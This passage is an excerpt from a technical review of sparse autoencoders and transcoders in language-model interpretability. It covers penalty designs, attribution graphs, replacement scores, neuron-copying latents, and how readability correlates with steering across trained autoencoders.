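$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

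They prove an upper limit on the average side effect of changing one latent, and the limit falls as the squared overlaps fall. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that later layers read every latent by measuring the activation along its direction.

There is also a limit to how far the overlaps can fall. With *n* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others add up, on average, to at least

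$$\frac{n}{m} - 1$$

With the experiment's 65,536 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the minimum is 27.4, and randomly chosen directions would average only slightly more, at 28.4. The penalty therefore can't do much more than separate latents that are unusually similar. These probably include latents for related concepts, such as French and Spanish, which the target model may also represent with similar directions. Forcing them apart could make steering cleaner but describe the model less accurately.

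Miller and colleagues trained an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B further on mathematical problems, with 20 active latents and the penalty weight λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. They then fixed the latents' directions and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap and did not significantly change readability or accuracy on school-level maths problems.

Whenever the latent for a first name became active, the intervention replaced it with another latent. A successful edit changes the name without affecting the arithmetic. One problem was to calculate how many pages Mike writes in a year. When the researchers replaced the "Mike" latent with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. They tested 12 name latents on 3,960 problems and report that interventions became more isolated with the penalty.

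This is one of the few studies to vary a constraint and measure its effect on targeted edits. But each value of λ also produced a different language model, because fine-tuning adapted the model to its SAE. The improvement could come from the SAE, the adapted model or both. Accuracy on maths problems also doesn't measure faithfulness to the original Gemma, since a model can solve the same problems in a different way.

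*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a related penalty, which makes each general latent's encoder direction perpendicular to the decoder directions of the other general latents. If the encoder is then applied to the SAE's own output, one general latent's activity doesn't affect the value of another. The penalty greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

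Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, constrained the connections between latents instead. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and another on its output. Ordinary SAEs would make both lists of active latents short, but each output latent might still depend on nearly all the active input latents. The new loss penalises these dependencies:

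$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial f^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial f^{\text{in}}_j}\right|$$

In this formula, *x* and *y* are the MLP's input and output. Each derivative is the rate at which an output latent changes as an input latent changes, and the Jacobian is the full table of these derivatives. With tens of thousands of latents on each side, the full table would be too large to compute. But only *k* latents are active on each side, so at most *k*² entries matter, which is 1,024 here because *k* is 32. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs for a controlled comparison.

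In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made the connections much sparser. Reconstruction and the target model's performance got slightly worse, and the latents' readability scores stayed about the same. The connections were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, so the sparsity seems to reflect something the models learned. Standard readability scores barely distinguish trained models from random ones.

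If the Jacobian is sparse, slightly changing an input latent should affect only a few output latents. Farnik and colleagues found that the relationship between input and output latents is close to linear, so this should often hold for larger changes too. But the Jacobian covers only one MLP. Information can also bypass the MLP through the residual stream, and the loss doesn't measure how later layers use that information or the MLP's output.

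### What the comparisons leave open

SAEs trained under different constraints can be matched on L0 or on prediction loss, but usually not on both. The choice matters in Braun and colleagues' results for layer 6, where readability differs by 0.10 at similar loss but does not differ at similar L0. Matching on loss suits someone who needs a certain level of faithfulness and wants the most readable SAE that provides it, while matching on L0 isolates the effect of the training objective more cleanly.

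The runs being compared also need the same training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma 2's activations for medical text only. These explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs and had more readable medical latents. But they also had a narrower range of text to represent, so the result doesn't show that the trade-off can be avoided. A fair test of a constraint would use medical text to train SAEs both with and without it.

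The baseline in each of these studies is itself a sparse model, so the experiments measure only what is lost by adding or replacing a constraint. A finding that nothing is lost means nothing beyond what was already lost to sparsity. The experiments also compare averages over thousands of latents. Two training runs don't produce the same latents, so there may be no single "French" latent to compare between them. If a constraint changes the latents without changing any score, comparing matched runs can't show which set is closer to the target model's own features.

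The table below compares each method with its closest baseline. "Not measured" means that the main experiments did not include steering, ablation or any other edit to the latents.

| Constraint | Change in readability | Change in fidelity | Change in intervention success |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | None at equal L0; higher at equal loss in two of three layers | Better predictions at low L0; worse reconstruction of activations | Lower RAVEL score |
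| Short end-to-end fine-tuning | Mixed, depending on the SAE and test | Removes 20–50% of the extra prediction loss | RAVEL better for ReLU, worse for TopK |
| Matryoshka nesting | Similar on GPT-2, with less absorption; slightly lower on CLIP | Worse reconstruction than Tree SAE | Lower steering score on CLIP, but most Top-k latents were dead |
| Tree structure | Similar to Matryoshka | Better than Matryoshka and Top-k | Not measured |
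| Penalty on discarded latents | Monosemanticity up by 0.008 to 0.128 | Variance explained changes by −0.001 to +0.005 | Not measured |
| Ratio penalty | Monosemanticity changes by −0.001 to +0.076 | Variance explained up by 0.001 to 0.024 | Not measured |
| Pruning and concept latents | 0.154 to 0.244, mostly from pruning | ImageNet accuracy 74.07% to 73.78% | 0.198 to 0.261, all from pruning |
| Orthogonality penalty | Similar | Maths accuracy similar, but in an adapted model | More isolated edits, also in an adapted model |
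| Jacobian penalty | Similar | Slightly worse | Not measured |

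## Transcoders compared with the layers they replace

Transcoders give researchers a more direct way to study what is lost through sparsity itself, which they can't learn from training runs that compare one sparse model with another. A transcoder usually replaces the MLP in one layer, and the MLP has its own units, called neurons. Researchers can therefore compare the transcoder with both the complete MLP and a simplified version that keeps only the most active neurons.

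### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how a language model arrives at a particular next token. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder's outputs for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model, in which attention works as before.

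For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up across layers, because a small error in one layer changes the input to the next.

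To explain how the model processes a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors that rescale activations before each layer. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but this is not evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLPs well. Even a transcoder whose latents never activated would produce a match, because the error terms would contain the entire MLP output.

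With everything else frozen, an earlier latent *s* contributes a fixed amount to the input of a later latent *t*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the value of latent *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to *t*. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings (vectors representing the prompt's tokens), the error terms and the possible output tokens. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into latents that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, which in turn promote the output "DAG". In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

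### How much of the graph passes through error terms

Error terms have no labels and no incoming edges, so the computation can't be traced back past them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a partly scrambled request to write malware. The graph contains readable latents related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request.

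The replacement score measures how common this is. Researchers take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one, and multiply the edges along each path to the output. Every path starts at either an embedding or an error term, and the score is the embeddings' share of the total influence *I*:

$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{I_{\text{embeddings}}}{I_{\text{embeddings}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

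The completeness score is a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained paths. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the share of each node's input that comes from latents or embeddings, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

If this share is 80% for every node, completeness is 0.8, but with three steps in every path, the replacement score is only 0.8³, or 0.51. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement score. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. With these path lengths, the same calculation gives replacement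 scores of 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers in the original model, the shorter graph misses this. A transcoder can get a higher replacement score while giving a less faithful account of the mechanism.

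Even by this measure, much of the computation usually remains unexplained. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) calculated replacement scores for nine public sets of transcoders. The median scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.66, so between about a third and three-fifths of the influence on the output came from error terms.

### Keeping only the most active neurons

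Ameisen and colleagues also tried zeroing every neuron below a threshold and found that both kinds of transcoder did much better. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result on Gemma 3 4B, where the remaining neurons had a high KL divergence and a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1. They then added a simple correction. They treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units, kept the *k* largest on each token, with *k* between 32 and 128, and multiplied the output by a trained matrix *W*:

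$$\hat{y} = W \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\, d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's value and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the output. Since $W$ is the same for every token, the correction only changes each neuron's output direction from $d_i$ to $W d_i$, without adding any units. The correction brought KL divergence below that of the transcoders, including in the other models tested, but FVU was still higher than the transcoders'.

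Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained linear connection from the layer's input to its output, and later a further correction for each neuron. These additions recovered more of the layer's output, which lowered FVU, but they did not lower KL divergence, so the model's predictions were no more faithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is similarly irrelevant to behaviour. A transcoder has lower FVU than the corrected neurons, yet the neurons preserve the predictions better.

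The comparison with transcoders is not quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction to reduce both FVU and KL divergence, while the transcoders were not trained on KL divergence. Transcoders might also improve with short fine-tuning like that Karvonen used on SAEs. The result therefore supports the claim that FVU is a poor guide to functional faithfulness more strongly than the claim that neurons are better units than latents.

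### Latents that copy neurons

Many transcoder latents turn out to be close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. The neuron's decoder direction is simply the direction it adds to the output. Its encoder direction takes more work to define, because neurons in these models multiply two readings of the input:

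$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. The neuron's value is most sensitive to the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when it is large and positive, and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when it is large and negative. These two directions serve as the neuron's encoder directions.

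Neuron features made up a minority of latents but a majority of latent activations in the later layers of Gemma 3. The table covers the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which Google DeepMind released for these models. The first two columns of results come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column averages results over the second half of each model, with a threshold of 0.7.

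| Gemma 3 model | Share of latents | Share of activations | Share of activations, second-half average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The stricter average does not rise steadily with model size. The share of latents rises partly because larger models have more neurons to copy, while all four transcoders have about 262,000 latents per layer. In the first half of each model, neuron features accounted for only 12–27% of activations.

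A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons. In these cases, the transcoder has mostly picked out a subset of a neuron's activations rather than found a new direction, and that subset may be easier to label.

### Comparing Jacobians

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output on a given token but respond differently than the layer does when the input changes. For example, 2*x* and 3 − *x* both equal 2 when *x* is 1. If *x* rises to 1.1, the first rises to 2.2 and the second falls to 1.9. This matters for interventions because an edit in an earlier layer changes the MLP's input.

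Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian, its table of derivatives from input to output, with the MLP's. For a transcoder, each active latent *f* adds one term, made from its decoder direction $d_f$ and its encoder direction $e_f$:

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

The scores here are cosine similarities with the MLP's Jacobian, with each Jacobian treated as one long list of numbers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while all its other latents scored only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the later layers of all six Gemma Scope transcoders tested, except the last few layers, where the other latents did better. The same number of top neurons, with no trained correction, scored 0.1–0.2 higher than the transcoders.

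A perfect score is impossible with so few terms, but the best possible approximation with the same number of terms did not score much higher than the neurons. Sparsity alone therefore does not explain the transcoders' low scores.

This test somewhat favours neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron also copies one of those terms. A latent for a concept spread over dozens of neurons matches no single term. Still, if such latents captured how the layer responds to its input, adding them should have improved the total, but the total hardly improved. The comparison covers only very small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether it predicts the effects of larger interventions.

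### Stability across training seeds

If a latent reflects something in the target model, retraining the transcoder with a different random seed should usually recover it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, differing only in random seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as recurring if some latent in the other run matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder directions.

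With 32,000 latents, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million latents, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Only 22,000 of the million recurred, slightly more than the 20,480 units the layer has when each neuron counts twice. Many of the remaining latents had also changed little in training. The median cosine similarity between their encoder directions and their random starting directions was 0.48, compared with close to zero for neuron features.

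JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred across training runs, but it had only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 stable latents therefore did not copy a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. The Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU, so their latents that do not copy neurons may be more stable than the TopK results suggest. But stable latents can still be unfaithful, because two runs with the same data and training objective can produce the same error.

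### Where transcoders do better

Transcoder latents are much better than neurons at isolating some specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, or bigrams, such as "social security". For each bigram, they chose the latent or neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated that latent or neuron contained the bigram. On Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the bigram for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. The advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder with nested dictionaries and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

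This difference was mostly not visible in classification scores. Classifiers built from neurons separated the bigrams from similar text with a mean AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 113 broader tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single latent in every model tested. Evidently, a neuron can help detect a concept even if it does not mainly represent that concept.

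Latents are also easier to read than neurons when they are only moderately active. In a sort test, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten passages for each of two units and had it match a new passage to one of the units. Neurons and latents scored about the same when the passages came from their strongest activations, but neurons scored noticeably worse when the passages covered the whole range of activations.

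A transcoder can make a group of neurons more readable. For example, when Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". An early TopK transcoder had latents that responded only to "red" in the examples that activated them most. One latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' directions. Such a latent combines neurons that the model uses together, and its label is more accurate than any of those neurons' labels.

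The Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons when L0 was between 10 and 100, the range researchers normally use for graphs, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not. The Gemma Scope result is consistent with the neurons' advantage in KL divergence because the replacement score depends on how much of each layer's output is left in error terms. A transcoder with lower FVU can explain more of the graph even if the replacement model's predictions are worse.

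### Checks on other models and methods

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) tested transcoders on FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates images from text. In three layers, they trained transcoders and SAEs with the same architecture and settings to reproduce the MLP's output. The transcoders received the MLP's input, while the SAEs received the output itself. At the same level of sparsity, the transcoders were as faithful as the SAEs or slightly more so, although their task was harder. This result supports transcoders as an alternative to SAEs, but the comparison did not include pruned neurons.

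Mazur and colleagues also used attribution graphs to choose which latents to edit. In one experiment, they tried to override the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same number of edits, editing latents chosen from the graph succeeded more often than editing the target latent alone, and destroyed the object less often than editing latents chosen because they were active at the same time. The labellers did not know which method produced each image. This is good evidence that a graph can help find useful controls even though it is incomplete.

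In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtained units by approximating a weight matrix from the target model as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method matched the replacement fidelity of transcoders with less than 1% of the data. They compared circuits, the small sets of units needed for a task, only when the full replacements' prediction losses were within 0.001 of each other, because a circuit could otherwise score well by reproducing a poor replacement. In these comparisons, their circuits typically needed fewer connections than the transcoders'.

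### What replacement shows about a single latent

As with end-to-end SAEs, very different sets of latents can make equally good transcoders, so a successful replacement does not show that the model uses any particular latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder whose encoder directions started as noisy copies of the neurons' directions. After training, 92% of its latents had encoders fairly close to a neuron's, compared with 11% for a transcoder that started from random directions. Both reached the same loss, though the one that started from the neurons' directions reached it sooner. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might work differently from the original layer on unusual inputs.

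Testing a single latent requires changing it in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues did this for every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Some of this agreement may be automatic, because the experiment freezes the attention patterns and so preserves the direct connections from which the graph was built. If a graph contains the chain A → B → C, suppressing A almost has to reduce B, so the effect on C is the more informative test.

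A broader test compared how the original and local replacement models responded to the same changes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The largest transcoders were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test, although they had lower reconstruction error. Setting latents to zero often did not change the output meaningfully, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that a latent often captures only part of the mechanism that its label describes.

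Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment on addition shows why even ablation can mislead. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they identified 87 latents that wrote to the part of the output used for addition. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Ablating the 63 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while ablating the 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider the 24 artefacts of training. But ablating all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. The 24 latents may therefore contain information that the model needs when the other 63 are ablated.

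## Comparisons across many trained autoencoders

Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours to measure how well a single SAE steers a model, but only 8 to 12 minutes to measure how readable its latents are. If readability predicted how well an SAE steers, the quick test could replace the slow one for choosing an SAE. They trained 90 SAEs to find out whether it does.

### Readability and steering in 90 SAEs

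Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on a middle layer of one of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B or Qwen 2.5 3B). For each model, Wang and colleagues combined five SAE designs (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) with six levels of sparsity, from an L0 of about 50 to about 820. They then averaged the judge's readability score and the AxBench steering score over 100 random latents from each SAE.

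To compare the averages, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the more readable SAE also steers better, and disagrees if it steers worse. With *A* agreeing pairs, *D* disagreeing pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three SAEs rank 1, 2, 3 for readability and 1, 3, 2 for steering. The rankings put two of the three pairs in the same order and one pair in the opposite order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

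Tau for all 90 SAEs was slightly lower, at 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The more readable SAE was also better for steering in 2,599 of the 4,005 pairs (65%, compared with 50% expected by chance) and worse in the other 1,406. The table also gives tau for SAEs with the same L0 or the same design. The p-value is the probability of a tau at least this far from zero if the steering scores are shuffled at random.

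| SAEs compared | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.298 | 0.0002 |
| L0 about 50 | 0.543 | 0.003 |
| L0 about 80 | 0.352 | 0.074 |
| L0 about 160 | 0.181 | 0.38 |
| L0 about 320 | 0.181 | 0.37 |
| L0 about 520 | −0.219 | 0.28 |
| L0 about 820 | −0.048 | 0.85 |
| JumpReLU | 0.425 | 0.016 |
| TopK | 0.386 | 0.027 |
| ReLU | 0.360 | 0.039 |
| BatchTopK | 0.320 | 0.071 |
| Gated | −0.203 | 0.26 |

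The link between readability and steering was clearest in the sparsest SAEs. The negative values for Gated SAEs and for an L0 of about 520 could easily be chance, so they are not evidence that more readable SAEs steer worse. The overall tau of 0.298 is not evidence of that either, because it is positive. It is weak, though, so readability is a poor guide to steering.

The true correlation could also be stronger than 0.298. Each latent's steering score comes from only five instructions and its readability score from only 14 passages, and random error in either score pulls tau towards zero. But the p-values are probably too small, because their calculation assumes the SAEs are independent and many share a target model and a design.

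### Sparsity as a common cause

A correlation like this can help someone choose among existing SAEs similar to the ones tested. It can't show that making an SAE more readable would make it steer better, because one training choice may affect both. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, where they trained over 10,000 image classifiers to find out what predicts performance on new data. They considered a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random. Its tau with the gap between training and test performance was 0.362, because depth affects that gap. When they compared only networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged over the settings, the figure fell to 0.11.

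L0 is the obvious common cause for SAEs. Lowering it makes latents active on less text, which tends to make them easier to describe. It also makes the readability test easier. Wang and colleagues gave the judge four passages chosen because the latent was active and ten random ones, each 21 tokens long. At an L0 of 820, the average latent is active on 5% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered evenly, the latent would be active somewhere in about two-thirds of the random passages, compared with 6% at an L0 of 50. The real figures are lower because the test ignores very weak activations, but the judge's task is still harder when L0 is high.

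Among SAEs with the same L0, the average tau was only 0.165, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The published coefficients imply that the two measures agreed on the order of 58% of pairs with about the same L0, compared with 66% of pairs with different L0s. Sparsity therefore probably explains part of the overall link.

Even the comparisons at equal L0 are not well controlled. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, who change one setting and hold the rest fixed, Wang and colleagues fix only L0 and let both the SAE design and the language model vary. As a result, 75 of the 105 pairs at each sparsity level compare SAEs for different language models. If one language model is easier to steer and its latents happen to be easier to describe, the two measures will agree on those pairs whatever the SAEs are like. A cleaner test would compare the five designs on the same language model at the same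 L0, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

Differences in L0 also complicate the results for reconstruction. Across the 90 SAEs, variance explained correlated negatively with readability (tau = −0.41) and steering (−0.20), as did loss recovered (−0.43 and −0.24). Wang and colleagues believe that readability and steering diverge because researchers train SAEs for reconstruction rather than control, and they see these correlations as support. They may be right, but raising L0 improves reconstruction and usually lowers readability, so L0 could produce much of this pattern even if reconstruction has no effect on steering.

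Lower L0 does not always mean better steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested steering with 13 public SAEs for the same layer, with different target sparsities, as a defence against prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Neither L0 nor FVU consistently predicted how well the defence worked.

### Selecting latents by token confidence

Most latents in the 90 SAEs steered badly. The average score for each language model was between 0.13 and 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quick way to find the useful latents. They run the model on the neutral opening "From my experience," with and without one latent amplified, and compare the probability of the most likely next token:

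$$\Delta C = \ln p_{\text{original}} - \ln p_{\text{amplified}}$$

The change in token confidence is 1.61 if the highest probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and −0.59 if it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Latents with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tested several small groups of candidates, such as the top one to five in each direction, and kept the group with the best steering score. Because the criterion doesn't use a latent's description, it can select latents that strongly affect the output in ways that don't match their labels.

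They compared it with the output score, an earlier criterion by Arad and colleagues that also measures a latent's effect on the model's predictions:

| Target model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence | Improvement over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

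The improvements in the last column average 30%, but the paper reports an average of 52.52%. It does not explain this figure, but its other results reproduce it exactly. Compared with no selection, selection by token confidence raised the steering score by 146.28%, 132.89% and 103.73% in the three models, and selection by output score raised it by 74.87%, 70.43% and 80.03%. The differences between these increases average 52.52 percentage points, so the reported figure is relative to the score without selection, not the score with selection by output score.

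Token confidence still did significantly better than the output score across the 90 SAEs, by 0.079 on average (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.131). But with Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, it reached only 0.143, while the output score reached 0.389.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the link between readability and steering vanishes after this selection. Their evidence changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2025 preprint, they compared readability with each SAE's percentage gain over its own score before selection, and found a tau of −0.069. But a weak link to percentage gain doesn't show that readability is useless among latents that steer well. If selection raises a readable SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one's from 0.10 to 0.30, the readable SAE steers better both before and after, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. Since readable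 SAEs tended to start with higher scores, this measure was biased against them.

The final version, published at ICLR 2026, instead uses the steering score after selection, which is a better test. Tau was 0.082 (p = 0.26, confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22), which suggests that an SAE's readability score does little to predict how well its selected latents steer. But the interval allows for a weak positive link, and for TopK SAEs alone tau was 0.47 (p = 0.008). None of the negative values for individual designs, sparsity levels or language models was significant.

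The abstract makes the stronger claim that readability and steering diverge among the most effective latents. The test can't support this, because the readability score is still an average over all 100 latents, while the steering score covers only a few of them. An SAE could have 95 unreadable latents and five readable ones that steer very well. Its average readability would be low and its selected steering score high, even though its most effective latents were the readable ones. Steering scores based on so few latents are also noisier than an average over 100, which by itself would weaken the correlation.

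### Individual latents and vague descriptions

In a more direct test, the same paper steered with only the most readable 10% of the latents in each SAE. Compared with using all 100, the average score fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen. It fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of language model and design. Plots of individual latents showed a loose relationship between readability and steering. Highly readable latents appeared at every level of steering, and latents that steered strongly appeared at almost every level of readability.

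This result comes closest of any in the paper to showing that readable latents steer worse. It is compatible with the positive correlation across SAEs, because sparser SAEs could be more readable and steer better on average even if the most readable latents within each SAE steer worse than the rest. Researchers therefore can't use a correlation between SAE averages to decide which latent to choose.

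Part of the drop may come from the descriptions rather than the latents. In one example from the paper, a Gemma latent described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" had a readability score of only 0.57, as expected from such a vague description, but a steering score of 1.32. The sample output is a sentence about a shop planning to open a new branch. It contains words for actions, but so does nearly every English sentence, so the judge could give a high concept rating even if the latent did nothing. By contrast, a latent for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions, a concept much harder to produce by accident, had a perfect readability score and a steering score of zero.

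Vague descriptions can both lower the readability score and raise the steering score, which would make readable latents look worse at steering than they are. Rating unsteered responses against the same descriptions would show how large this effect is.

### SAEBench's comparison of designs

SAEBench covers more SAEs and more kinds of usefulness, though it has no steering score like AxBench's. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They used Wang and colleagues' five designs, Matryoshka SAEs, and P-annealing, a ReLU variant that changes its sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000. All of them were trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing two designs at the same width and L0 is much closer to a controlled experiment than correlating scores across a mixed pool of SAEs.

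The suite's eight measures are loss recovered, automated readability, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, sparse probing and unlearning. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. The unlearning test sets selected latents to negative values to remove the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and checks that the model keeps its other knowledge.

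At L0s between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs, which have a nested design, did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher who ranked SAEs by loss recovered would have rejected the design that separated concepts best. Hierarchical SAEs led by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

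Some of these wins matter more than others. Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation at all. The nested design also had no advantage on spurious correlation removal in Pythia 160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly. The RAVEL result is the most relevant to interventions. Above an L0 of 200, the nested design was often no better than the other designs.

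Making SAEs wider can make them easier to read but less useful. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, readability and loss recovered generally improved in every design. But absorption got worse, and in most designs removing a fixed number of latents became less effective at removing a spurious correlation. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, with only slightly more absorption and generally better removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs of the other designs split concepts into many narrow latents. Each is easier to describe, but removing the whole concept requires finding all of them.

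Readability was often best at low L0, but loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation improved at higher L0. RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation did best above 400, far outside the range researchers normally use. If someone pooled these SAEs and correlated readability with RAVEL, differences in L0 alone would lower the correlation, which could be mistaken for evidence that readability makes interventions worse. In the pool of 90 SAEs, differences in L0 probably raised the correlation between readability and steering.

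The same SAEs can also score well on one kind of usefulness and poorly on the other. Wang and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen had a higher average steering score than those for the other two language models, but their RAVEL scores were all about 0.50, which is what an edit that does nothing would get. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing any new design at several L0s between 20 and 200 against baselines trained the same way, because otherwise an apparent improvement may come only from a difference in sparsity.

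## Experiments that intervene on single latents

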